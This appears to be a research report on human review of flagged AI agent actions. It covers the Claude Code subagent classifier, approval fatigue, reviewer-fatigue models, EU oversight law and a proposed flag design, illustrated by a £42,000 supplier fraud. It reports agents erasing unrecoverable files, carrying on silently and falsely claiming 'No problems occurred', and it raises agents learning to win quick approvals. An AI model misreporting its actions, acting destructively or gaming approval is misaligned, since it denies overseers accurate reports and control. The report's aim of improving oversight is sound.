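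Some monitoring software looks at whole sequences of actions. When a Claude Code session hands part of its work to a second agent, called a subagent, a classifier checks that work at three points. It reviews the task description before the subagent starts, each action as the subagent proposes it, and the subagent's full history at the end. If the last check raises a concern, Claude Code puts a security warning in front of the subagent's results.

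That last check could catch a pattern like the one in the table, but it comes after the actions have run, so it would be too late for the £42,000. The classifier also doesn't receive the results of the agent's actions. Anthropic removes them so that hostile text in a file or web page can't directly influence the classifier's output, so it evaluates the sequence mostly by what the agent tried to do.

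### Damage that nobody can undo

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents in 13 products misusing their access to files between February 2024 and March 2026. Most of the reports came from bug trackers. In 207 of them, somebody had suffered harm or demonstrated an attack. Of these cases, where the outcome was known, 40 per cent involved files or secrets that nobody could fully recover, 29 per cent took substantial effort to repair, and 31 per cent were easy to recover from.

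The agent's own account is a poor guide to whether anything has gone wrong. In 68 per cent of the reports that showed how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing had happened, and in 11 per cent it made false claims about events. One agent stated "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file. Reviewers often rely on the agent's own description or summary when deciding whether to approve the next step, which means they are partly relying on the agent to report its own mistakes.

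People did better than the agents at noticing harm. Where the reports showed whether the user had noticed it, 83 per cent had noticed immediately. That figure is probably too high, since users who never notice a harm, such as a missing file, don't report it.

### How much reviewers contributed

Zhong and colleagues also looked for causes, and a single report could have several. Failures in the software around the agent contributed to 218 of the 290 reports, mistakes by the AI model to 168, and user review to 105.

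In 80 of these 105 reports, the user had switched on automatic approval, so there was no prompt to read. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to approval fatigue, since users may otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. These users made a similar choice to the air traffic control units that switched off all their conflict alerts because too many were useless.

The other problem, in 31 reports, was a prompt that didn't tell the user enough. (Six reports involved both problems.) A prompt may show a short command that starts a script without showing what the script does, so approving the command authorises whatever the script contains. Even a careful reviewer can't learn much from such a prompt, and keeping it on the screen after she had answered wouldn't help her.

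Public reports can't show how often approvals go wrong, because people don't report the approvals that cause no trouble. The researchers also labelled causes by hand for only 100 reports, then had an AI agent label all 290 and reviewed its output. The counts are therefore better evidence of what can fail than of how often each failure occurs.

One widely repeated figure concerns ordinary use. *How to Configure Claude Code Permissions*, a guide on a software company's blog, reports that Anthropic's engineers found that developers approved 93 per cent of Claude Code's prompts. The guide adds that they did so "without careful review", but an approval rate can't show that, because some requests, such as most of those to run a project's tests, should be approved. Users also refused about one request in 14, so somebody was reading at least some of them. As with overridden drug warnings, checking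 a sample of individual approvals would be far more informative than the overall rate.

### A model of a tiring reviewer

If reviewers get worse as requests accumulate, then asking them about everything may be less safe than asking them about some things. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, tries to show when this would happen. The model gives each action a risk score. Actions below a threshold go ahead automatically, and the rest go to a reviewer, whose reliability depends on how many requests she has already handled:

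reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, requests handled − capacity)).

Suppose a reviewer's capacity is 25 requests. She catches every dangerous action among the first 25, and then the share she catches falls by two percentage points with each request. It reaches 60 per cent after 45 requests and 20 per cent after 65, where it stays.

Turan applied the model to 125 actions that a coding agent might take, many chosen to be hard to judge. A dangerous action can get through because the software allowed it automatically or because a tired reviewer approved it. Sending more actions to the reviewer reduces the first kind of failure and increases the second.

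| Reviewer's capacity | Share of actions to send for the best result | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if she reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every row, reviewing all the actions is worse than reviewing about two-thirds of them. But there were no human subjects, and Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way. In the equation, reviewers never recover, even after a break. They also start with perfect accuracy, which no real reviewer has. Turan labelled 83 of the 125 actions dangerous. The proportion is presumably tiny in ordinary work, so the best share to send for review could be very different.

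The labels are open to dispute. Turan had an AI model judge the same actions in three roles, and the "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 of them safe while the "cautious" one called only 45 safe. Some actions counted as missed dangers are therefore ones that another sensible person would have approved.

The model doesn't distinguish between clearing a flag and lowering its priority, but it suggests that asking about an approved action again would add to the reviewer's load, as repeated reminders did for doctors. A flag that stays on the screen but needs no response would add no load in the model, though a real reviewer would still have to look past it.

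### Fewer requests, better information or a different job

Turan proposes sending the reviewer fewer requests. This depends on the software reliably distinguishing safe actions from dangerous ones, which it failed to do in a test of 125 actions. To avoid automatically allowing any dangerous action, it had to send almost every safe one for review as well. A better AI model improved the sorting only slightly. Cutting requests should work best where a rule can reliably identify routine actions, and worst in the doubtful cases for which people want a reviewer.

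Zhong and colleagues put more weight on what the reviewer sees and when. Their file system, YoloFS, holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. The agent works without asking about each command. At the end, the user gets a list of the files it added, changed, renamed or deleted, and she can accept the changes, discard them or leave them for later. The agent can't accept its own changes. YoloFS still asks before the agent accesses sensitive files, because some actions, such as reading a password, can't be undone.

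The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a command had a hidden destructive side effect. In eight, the agent noticed the damage in a list of the changes and undid it. In the other three, the agent took the changes for part of the task, but the user could still accept or reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99 per cent of the time with or without YoloFS, but needed fewer answers from the user with it. These tests show that the changes reach the user in a reversible form, but not how well tired users would review the final list.

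File changes that wait for acceptance are closer to a persistent warning than the approval prompts are. They stay pending until somebody decides, and that person judges what happened to the files rather than what the agent said it would do. A payment system could likewise hold back a raised limit until the end of the day. The £42,000 payment is harder to handle this way, because delaying it makes the supplier wait, and reviewing a list of changes after the money has gone can't recover it.

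Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, think that neither fewer prompts nor better tools will be enough, because long use of automation wears down the skills reviewers need. They draw on research into aviation and other automated work, where operators who rarely intervene lose track of the situation and are least prepared when they have to take over. A user of an AI agent also has to check the agent while getting her own work done, which gives her a reason to rush the checking.

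They propose changes to the software and to the reviewer's working conditions. The software could ask for the reviewer's view before showing the agent's recommendation, or present related actions as one batch. An employer could schedule breaks, rotate staff, and keep approval away from people who benefit when the action goes ahead. The employer could also plant known errors among the requests. In the accounts department, this might be a fake request to raise a limit to £500,000, which would have no effect if approved. A reviewer who approved it would be due for a break or retraining.

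Reviews getting shorter while the approval rate stays the same would be another sign of trouble. British train drivers who cancelled a horn before it sounded would have stood out on a measure like this. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such measures amount to workplace surveillance and that an employer might use the data to judge performance. Reviewers who know they are being timed could also leave each prompt open longer before approving the action anyway.

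Mitchell and colleagues raise a problem that older alarm systems don't have. Developers may use people's approvals to train the next version of an agent. If a tired reviewer presses "Yes" to get rid of a prompt, the training may count that as a success, and later versions could produce smoother summaries that attract quick approvals. The paper presents this feedback loop as a possibility and doesn't show that it has happened. The risk is still a reason to record what an approval meant, since "I have read this and it is right" and "I wanted the prompt to go away" would otherwise look identical in the data.

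Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections, including that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent needs her to authorise actions as it works through a plan. Another objection is that better explanations will solve the problem. They agree that explanations help, but point out that these can be wrong and that users rarely study them closely. Their evidence on AI agents is the weakest part of their case, as it consists largely of users' own accounts and early studies of related tools, such as one on essay writing. They haven't tested their proposals on people who review agents, and they cite early evidence that users may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance.

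### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee effectively, while it is in use, any system the Act classes as high-risk. In Mitchell and colleagues' summary, an overseer must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's outputs, and disregard, override or reverse them. The overseer must also be able to intervene and to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong.

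The EU has postponed the requirements for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Even then, an agent that pays a company's suppliers would probably not count as high-risk.

Article 14 doesn't address what should happen to a warning after somebody acknowledges it, so a developer could argue that either clearing it or lowering its priority complies. The need to detect anomalies is a reason to keep approved flags where a later reviewer can find them, at least when several actions together may form the anomaly. The concern about automation bias is a reason to clear them if keeping them produces a long list of approvals that everybody has learned to trust.

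*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for human oversight, written partly in response to the Act. It distinguishes the person who corrects single outputs as they appear from those who look at patterns over days or weeks and can change the system itself. In the accounts department, someone in the second role might notice that reviewers had approved every payment-limit change for a month, but only if the company had kept searchable records of the approvals.

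They also warn of an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. A reviewer is in that position when she approves a one-line command without being able to see what it will do. The record shows that she approved it, although the prompt didn't give her enough information to refuse.

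## Comparing the cases and designing review of flagged AI actions

The table shows what happens in each industry when someone acknowledges a warning whose cause may still be present. The hospital row covers the San Francisco overdose, and the last row covers the approval prompts in Claude Code, Codex and Snowflake's agent.

| Case | The attention signal | What stays on display | What restores the warning | Who else can see it | What acknowledging can't release |
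|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process plants | Sound and blinking stop | Colour and symbol, until the value recovers | A second limit, or a new crossing after recovery | Anyone at the screen, including the next shift | The alarm, while the value is beyond its limit |
| US conflict alerts | The whole alert goes | Nothing the handbook mentions | Nothing the handbook mentions | Controllers at other positions, unless they agreed to suppress it | Nothing |
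| Sound-only conflict alerts in Europe | Sound stops | The visual alert | No rule reported for the sound | Whoever takes over the position | The visual alert |
| Two-stage conflict alerts in the Americas | The early advisory goes | No mark reported | A short-term alert, if loss of separation is imminent | Not reported | The short-term alert |
| British trains | Horn stops | A yellow and black disc, until the next magnet | Nothing; the next magnet gives a separate warning | Anyone in the cab | The TPWS brake |
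| Flight decks | Light and most sounds stop | The text, until a pilot clears it | The recall button | Both pilots | Continuous sounds, such as the stall warning |
| Drug orders | The alert goes | Apparently nothing | Nothing; the pharmacist got a separate alert | Apparently nobody | Nothing; the order goes ahead |
| AI agents | The prompt goes | A line in the transcript | Nothing | Anyone who reads the transcript | Nothing; the action runs |

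If a plant operator acknowledges an alarm by mistake, the noise and blinking stop but the warning stays on display. If a doctor or a reviewer of AI actions makes the same mistake, the click both removes the warning and lets the action go ahead. A careless click therefore has the greatest effect in the systems that leave the least on display. The best evidence of a safety benefit comes from TPWS, which the driver's acknowledgement does not affect.

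### The argument for clearing

A company flags an action to get a person's judgement on it, so the flag has served its purpose once a reviewer has given one. Flags that stay on the list make new ones harder to spot. Clearing them also seems to show who is responsible, since whoever clears a flag has made the decision on that action, and only the flags still listed need someone to review them.

The older industries give little reason to think that acknowledging a warning means someone has assessed it. British train drivers sometimes cancel the horn by habit, and the physician in San Francisco dismissed an overdose alert without considering the dose. Most acknowledgements may still be sound, as most overrides in the primary care study were. A company that cleared every flag on a click might usually be right, but its reviewers would have nothing on their screens to help them find the flags that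 were wrongly cleared.

Clutter is a problem, as the 747 crew near Bangkok found. Colour can also lose its effect. The FAA's guidance on flight-deck alerts, *AC 25.1322-1* (2010), recommends that manufacturers limit uses of red, amber and yellow for anything other than alerts, so that pilots don't become desensitised to them. Both problems are reasons to move an answered flag out of the way and turn it grey rather than clear it.

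Clearing a warning also doesn't make responsibility definite if colleagues can't see who cleared what. US air traffic controllers have to settle responsibility by talking, because FAA's *Chapter 5. Radar* requires them to coordinate when an alert involves another controller, unless the situation calls for immediate action. Grass Valley's separate colours for a fault and its acknowledgement make responsibility clearer than an empty screen would.

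Treating a click as accepting responsibility can also discourage people from clicking, as fear of blame does among US controllers. If pressing "acknowledge" made reviewers answerable for a payment, they might let the chime run instead.

### The argument for demoting

The opposite argument is that people make mistakes, circumstances change after they decide, and someone else often inherits the decision. Keeping the flag in a weaker form can help with all three.

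Operators make mistakes, but it is less clear that reminders catch them. British drivers still pass red signals with the yellow and black disc in front of them, and doctors in the New York study changed their minds about a repeated drug warning roughly one time in a thousand. Showing the same person a less prominent copy of the same warning will probably correct few mistakes. A reminder has to add information the operator didn't have, or go to someone who hasn't yet decided.

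Changing circumstances matter for finished actions too, though they are easiest to see in a filling tank or two converging aircraft. The 747's battery messages became far more important once other electrical supplies had failed. Similarly, a raised payment limit matters more after the supplier's bank account changes, even though nobody has touched the limit since.

The strongest reason to lower a warning's priority instead of clearing it is that someone else may take over the work and need the warning. The nurse in San Francisco needed one that the physician had already dismissed. US en route air traffic controllers can stop their planning tool from checking a particular aircraft for conflicts, but the FAA requires them to restart the check before they transfer control of the aircraft, unless the controllers have arranged otherwise. The next controller may not know why the first one stopped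 the check, even if the reason was good.

A reviewer's click is therefore not enough to clear a flag, but keeping every flag would recreate the standing alarms that plant operators learn to ignore. Companies need other evidence that an issue is resolved.

### A design for flagged actions

The design that follows is an inference from the older industries, and nobody appears to have tested it on people who review AI agents. It has four rules:

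1. Acknowledging a flag always stops the attention signal and never deletes the record.
2. A flag clears only when something other than the click shows that the matter is closed.
3. Any other flag that somebody has answered stays on display with a lower priority, an owner and an expiry time.
4. An irreversible action waits for a decision, and acknowledging its flag does not release it.

The fourth rule requires two buttons where AI products usually have one. "Acknowledge" means "I have seen this". It stops the chime and puts the reviewer's name on the flag. "Accept" means "I have judged this action to be right", and only this button releases a payment. A reviewer who is on the telephone can then stop the chime without releasing a £42,000 payment.

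Three kinds of evidence can close a matter: a log showing that the system blocked the action, a check that the old value is back after somebody reversed the action, or a document showing that the flag was false, such as a signed contract that allows a limit of £50,000. The OPC Foundation's *5.8 Alarm model* has a comparable rule for latched alarms in factories. If an operator tries to reset one while the problem persists, the reset has no effect and the software returns an error.

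The weak point is the quality of the evidence. If a reviewer could clear a flag by attaching any document, a forged letter would be enough. The evidence has to come from a source that neither the agent nor the person requesting the change controls, such as the company's contract file or a call to a phone number the company already had.

Whether an action is reversible can also depend on what happens next. A change to a payment limit is easy to undo until a payment that relies on the new limit goes out. So the company can let the agent change the limit immediately, but while the flag on that change is open, every payment that depends on the new limit needs its own flag.

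### States and transitions

A flag has four states.

| State | On the reviewer's screen | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| New | A red line at the top of the list, with a chime | Carry out the action if it is reversible; otherwise wait |
| Acknowledged | A red line below the new flags, with no chime, the reviewer's name and a deadline for deciding | The same |
| Accepted | A grey line on the supplier's record, with an owner, a reason and an expiry time | Carry out the action |
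| Cleared | Nothing, though anyone can search the record | Nothing further, if the reviewer rejected the action; otherwise carry on |

The grey line belongs on the supplier's record because a reviewer will need it when the agent is about to pay that supplier.

| From | To | What causes the change |
|---|---|---|
| New | Acknowledged | A reviewer presses "acknowledge" |
| New or acknowledged | Accepted | A reviewer accepts the action and gives a reason |
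| New or acknowledged | Cleared | A reviewer rejects the action, and a check confirms that it never ran or that somebody has reversed it |
| New, acknowledged or accepted | Cleared | Evidence shows that the flag was false |
| Accepted | Cleared | Somebody reverses the action, and a check confirms it |
| Acknowledged | New | The deadline passes without a decision |
| Accepted | New | A re-alert trigger |
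| Cleared | New | A bad outcome comes to light |

The software also needs a rule for when it loses track of a flag's state, for instance after a crash. Under the OPC Foundation's model, a system that restarts and can't tell whether an alarm was suppressed has to treat it as not suppressed. Review software could likewise reset a flag to "new" when it has lost the flag's state.

Companies will want to limit what a reviewer can suppress. The factory model allows a maximum time for shelving an alarm, after which the alarm returns even if the operator asked for longer. Allendoerfer and colleagues suggested that software should prevent users from suppressing alerts for an aircraft transmitting an emergency code. The equivalent in an accounts department would be to remove the "always allow" option for any change to a supplier's bank details.

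### What brings a flag back

Five events can re-alert reviewers to an accepted flag.

| Trigger | Example | Who gets the flag | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | The expiry time passes with no contract on file | A second reviewer | The re-alarm timer in factory software |
| Higher severity | The agent raises the same limit again, to £200,000 | The owner | The FAA researchers' snooze proposal |
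| A related action | The agent changes the supplier's bank account | The owner, with both flags together | Reflash on shared alarms in nuclear plants |
| A bad outcome | The supplier says that a payment never arrived | The owner and a supervisor | The TPWS brake, which responds to what the train does |
| A change of reviewer | The owner goes home | Her replacement, as one list | Restarting conflict checks before a handover |

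The timer is the easiest of these to get wrong. In the OPC Foundation's version, an alarm that has not returned to normal within a set time restarts as if new and loses any acknowledgment. An agent's finished action never returns to normal, so a plain timer would bring back every accepted flag. When the time runs out, the software should look for the missing evidence, clear the flag if the evidence is there, and re-alert if it isn't.

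The factory timer also resets the alarm's start time to the moment of the re-alarm. A review list should keep the original time as well, because a reviewer needs to know how long a limit has been too high. A company also cannot copy the timer's length from the software standard, because IEC's *OPC unified architecture* (2026), the international edition of the factory model, leaves alarm response times to plant alarm standards such as IEC 62682.

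Reviewers need a way to close a flag that keeps returning. Systems that follow the factory model can count how often an alarm has come back, and some use the count to raise its priority. For AI agents, a second reviewer's check could serve as the missing evidence if she looks at the documents before she sees the first reviewer's decision. Otherwise her check would be no more independent than the pharmacist's was in San Francisco. If she can't settle the matter either, it should go to a supervisor.

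When a new reviewer takes over at the end of a shift, the accepted flags can stay grey instead of all turning red, which would give her too many warnings at once. She gets a single item listing them, and the previous reviewer remains the owner until she accepts it. The FAA's flight-deck guidance similarly lets manufacturers combine several alerts that follow from one another into a single higher-level alert. Flags on related actions can be combined in the same way, since the useful information is how they are connected.

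Other people in the department don't need the chime. IFATCA's policy has been that a short-term conflict alert should appear only at the radar position concerned. A reviewer who isn't involved with this supplier can find the flag on its record if she needs it.

### One supplier and three actions

In the earlier example of the fraudster's letter, the company lets the agent change company records at once because the company can reverse those changes, but it holds payments. One reviewer works until 13:00, when a colleague takes over.

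| Time | What happens | Limit flag | Bank account flag | Payment flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The agent raises the limit from £10,000 to £50,000, citing the letter | New | | |
| 10:02 | The reviewer presses "acknowledge" while on the telephone | Acknowledged | | |
| 10:15 | She reads the letter and accepts the change, giving "large order expected" as the reason | Accepted until 17:00 tomorrow | | |
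| 11:00 | The agent changes the supplier's bank account, citing the same letter | New, because of the related action | New | |
| 11:05 | She accepts both | Accepted | Accepted | |
| 13:00 | Her colleague takes over and takes on the list of open flags | Accepted, with a new owner | Accepted, with a new owner | |
| 14:00 | The agent asks to pay an invoice for £42,000 | New | New | New; the payment waits |
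| 14:01 | The colleague presses "acknowledge" and the chime stops | Acknowledged | Acknowledged | Acknowledged; the payment still waits |
| 14:20 | He rings the supplier on the number in last year's contract and learns that nobody there sent a letter | Acknowledged | Acknowledged | Acknowledged |
| 14:25 | He rejects the payment, and the bank's records confirm that no money has left | Acknowledged | Acknowledged | Cleared |
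| 14:40 | He restores the old limit and account, and a program confirms both values | Cleared | Cleared | Cleared |

The re-alert at 11:00 achieved nothing because it went to the person who had already believed the letter. The same information reached someone new at 14:00, the last point at which it could save the money. He saw one alert with three parts, including a line about how one letter had led to changes in both the limit and the account that day.

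He could still have accepted the payment without calling anyone. The money would have gone out, and the flags would have stayed open until they expired or the real supplier asked to be paid. The design gives him a reason to check but doesn't ensure that he checks well.

If the letter had been genuine, the call would have confirmed the order and the new account, and that evidence would have cleared the flags on the limit and the account. The payment would have gone out about 20 minutes late.

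A company could also require a call to the supplier before any change to the supplier's bank account. That rule would probably have exposed the fraud at 11:00, without any re-alerts. When a company knows how a kind of harm happens, a specific check like this is likely to work better than a general system of flags. Re-alerts are more useful for combinations of actions that nobody thought to write a rule about.

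### What re-alerts cost

Every re-alert takes a reviewer's time, and most will concern harmless actions. The numbers below are assumptions chosen to show how the costs behave.

Suppose reviewers get 200 flags a day and 2 per cent of them concern harmful actions. That makes 4 harmful actions and 196 harmless ones. If the reviewers wrongly accept 30 per cent of the harmful actions, 1.2 get through each day. Suppose also that they accept all the harmless ones, that re-alerts catch half of the 1.2, and that 5 per cent of the harmless actions set off a re-alert as well:

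harmful actions caught = 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 a day

false re-alerts = 0.05 × 196 = 9.8 a day.

The reviewers therefore handle about 10.4 re-alerts a day and catch 0.6 harmful actions a day, or three every five days. About one re-alert in 17 catches a harmful action. The next table varies the share of harmless actions that set off a re-alert and allows five minutes to review each re-alert.

| Harmless actions that set off a re-alert | False re-alerts a day | All re-alerts a day | Share that concern a harmful action | Reviewing time for each harmful action caught |
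|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0 | 2.6 | 23% | 21 minutes |
| 5% | 9.8 | 10.4 | 5.8% | 1 hour 27 minutes |
| 10% | 19.6 | 20.2 | 3.0% | 2 hours 48 minutes |
| 15% | 29.4 | 30.0 | 2.0% | 4 hours 10 minutes |
| 30% | 58.8 | 59.4 | 1.0% | 8 hours 15 minutes |

Re-alerts catch half of the 30 per cent of harmful actions that get through, which is 15 per cent of all harmful actions. If 15 per cent of harmless actions also come back, only 2 per cent of re-alerts concern a harmful action, the same share as for new flags, so a re-alert gives the reviewer no extra reason for suspicion. If harmless actions come back at a higher rate, re-alerts become nuisance alerts, and she would be right to take them less seriously than new flags.

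Even the bottom row might be worth its cost in wages. At £40 an hour, it comes to £330 for each harmful action caught, which is worthwhile if the typical harm is a £42,000 payment to a fraudster but far too much if it is a duplicate order for printer paper. The bigger problem is probably the strain on the reviewer's attention.

Turan's model of a tiring reviewer gives a rough idea of that cost. If each extra request lowered the share of harmful actions that reviewers catch by two percentage points, and all the day's re-alerts arrived before the new flags, fifteen re-alerts would raise the share they wrongly accept from 30 to 60 per cent. Reviewers would at first accept 2.4 harmful actions, and the re-alerts would catch half, leaving 1.2, the same number as with no re-alerts. Fifteen re-alerts a day correspond to a false rate of about 7 per cent. These assumptions are harsh, since real re-alerts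 would arrive throughout the day and could go to a separate reviewer, but they put the false rate at which re-alerts stop helping well below 15 per cent.

Allendoerfer and colleagues cite a much stricter standard from research in other fields. Professionals do better to ignore an alert and rely on their own judgement if it is right less than 70 per cent of the time. No row in the table is close to 70 per cent. But they also point out that when the event is rare, even an accurate system will mostly give false alerts. The original flags here are right only 2 per cent of the time, and the company still wants somebody to read them. The 70 per cent figure fits a controller, who is watching the aircraft anyway, better than a reviewer, who has no practical way to keep watching 197 accepted actions a day without help.

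The assumption that re-alerts catch half of the mistakes matters as much as the false rate. If every re-alert went back to the same reviewer with no new information, and she changed her mind as rarely as the doctors in New York did, re-alerts would catch one mistake every six or seven working years instead of 0.6 a day, and false re-alerts would still arrive every day.

The false rate depends mostly on how quickly evidence reaches the software. If contracts and purchase orders are on file before the expiry time for 95 per cent of harmless actions, the timer alone produces a false rate of 5 per cent. If they are missing for half of those actions, it produces 98 false re-alerts a day. A company with untidy records would do better to start with the related-action and bad-outcome triggers and leave the timer off.

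Accepted flags also accumulate between re-alerts. With about 197 new ones a day, each open for an average of five working days, nearly 1,000 would be open at any time. A single list of them would be useless, which is another reason to keep them on the suppliers' records.

Before turning on re-alerts, a company could measure its own rates by logging the re-alerts the software would have sent and having someone check a sample. The FAA recommends evaluating flight-deck alerts both alone and in combination, with pilots of varied backgrounds. A trial of re-alerts would similarly need real reviewers with a full day's work. The company could clear flags on acceptance one week and use re-alerts the next. With the numbers in the first calculation, about 36 harmful actions would get through in six weeks of clearing, compared with 18 in six weeks of re-alerts. That difference is probably large enough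 to distinguish from chance, provided that someone audits the accepted actions carefully enough to find the harmful ones.
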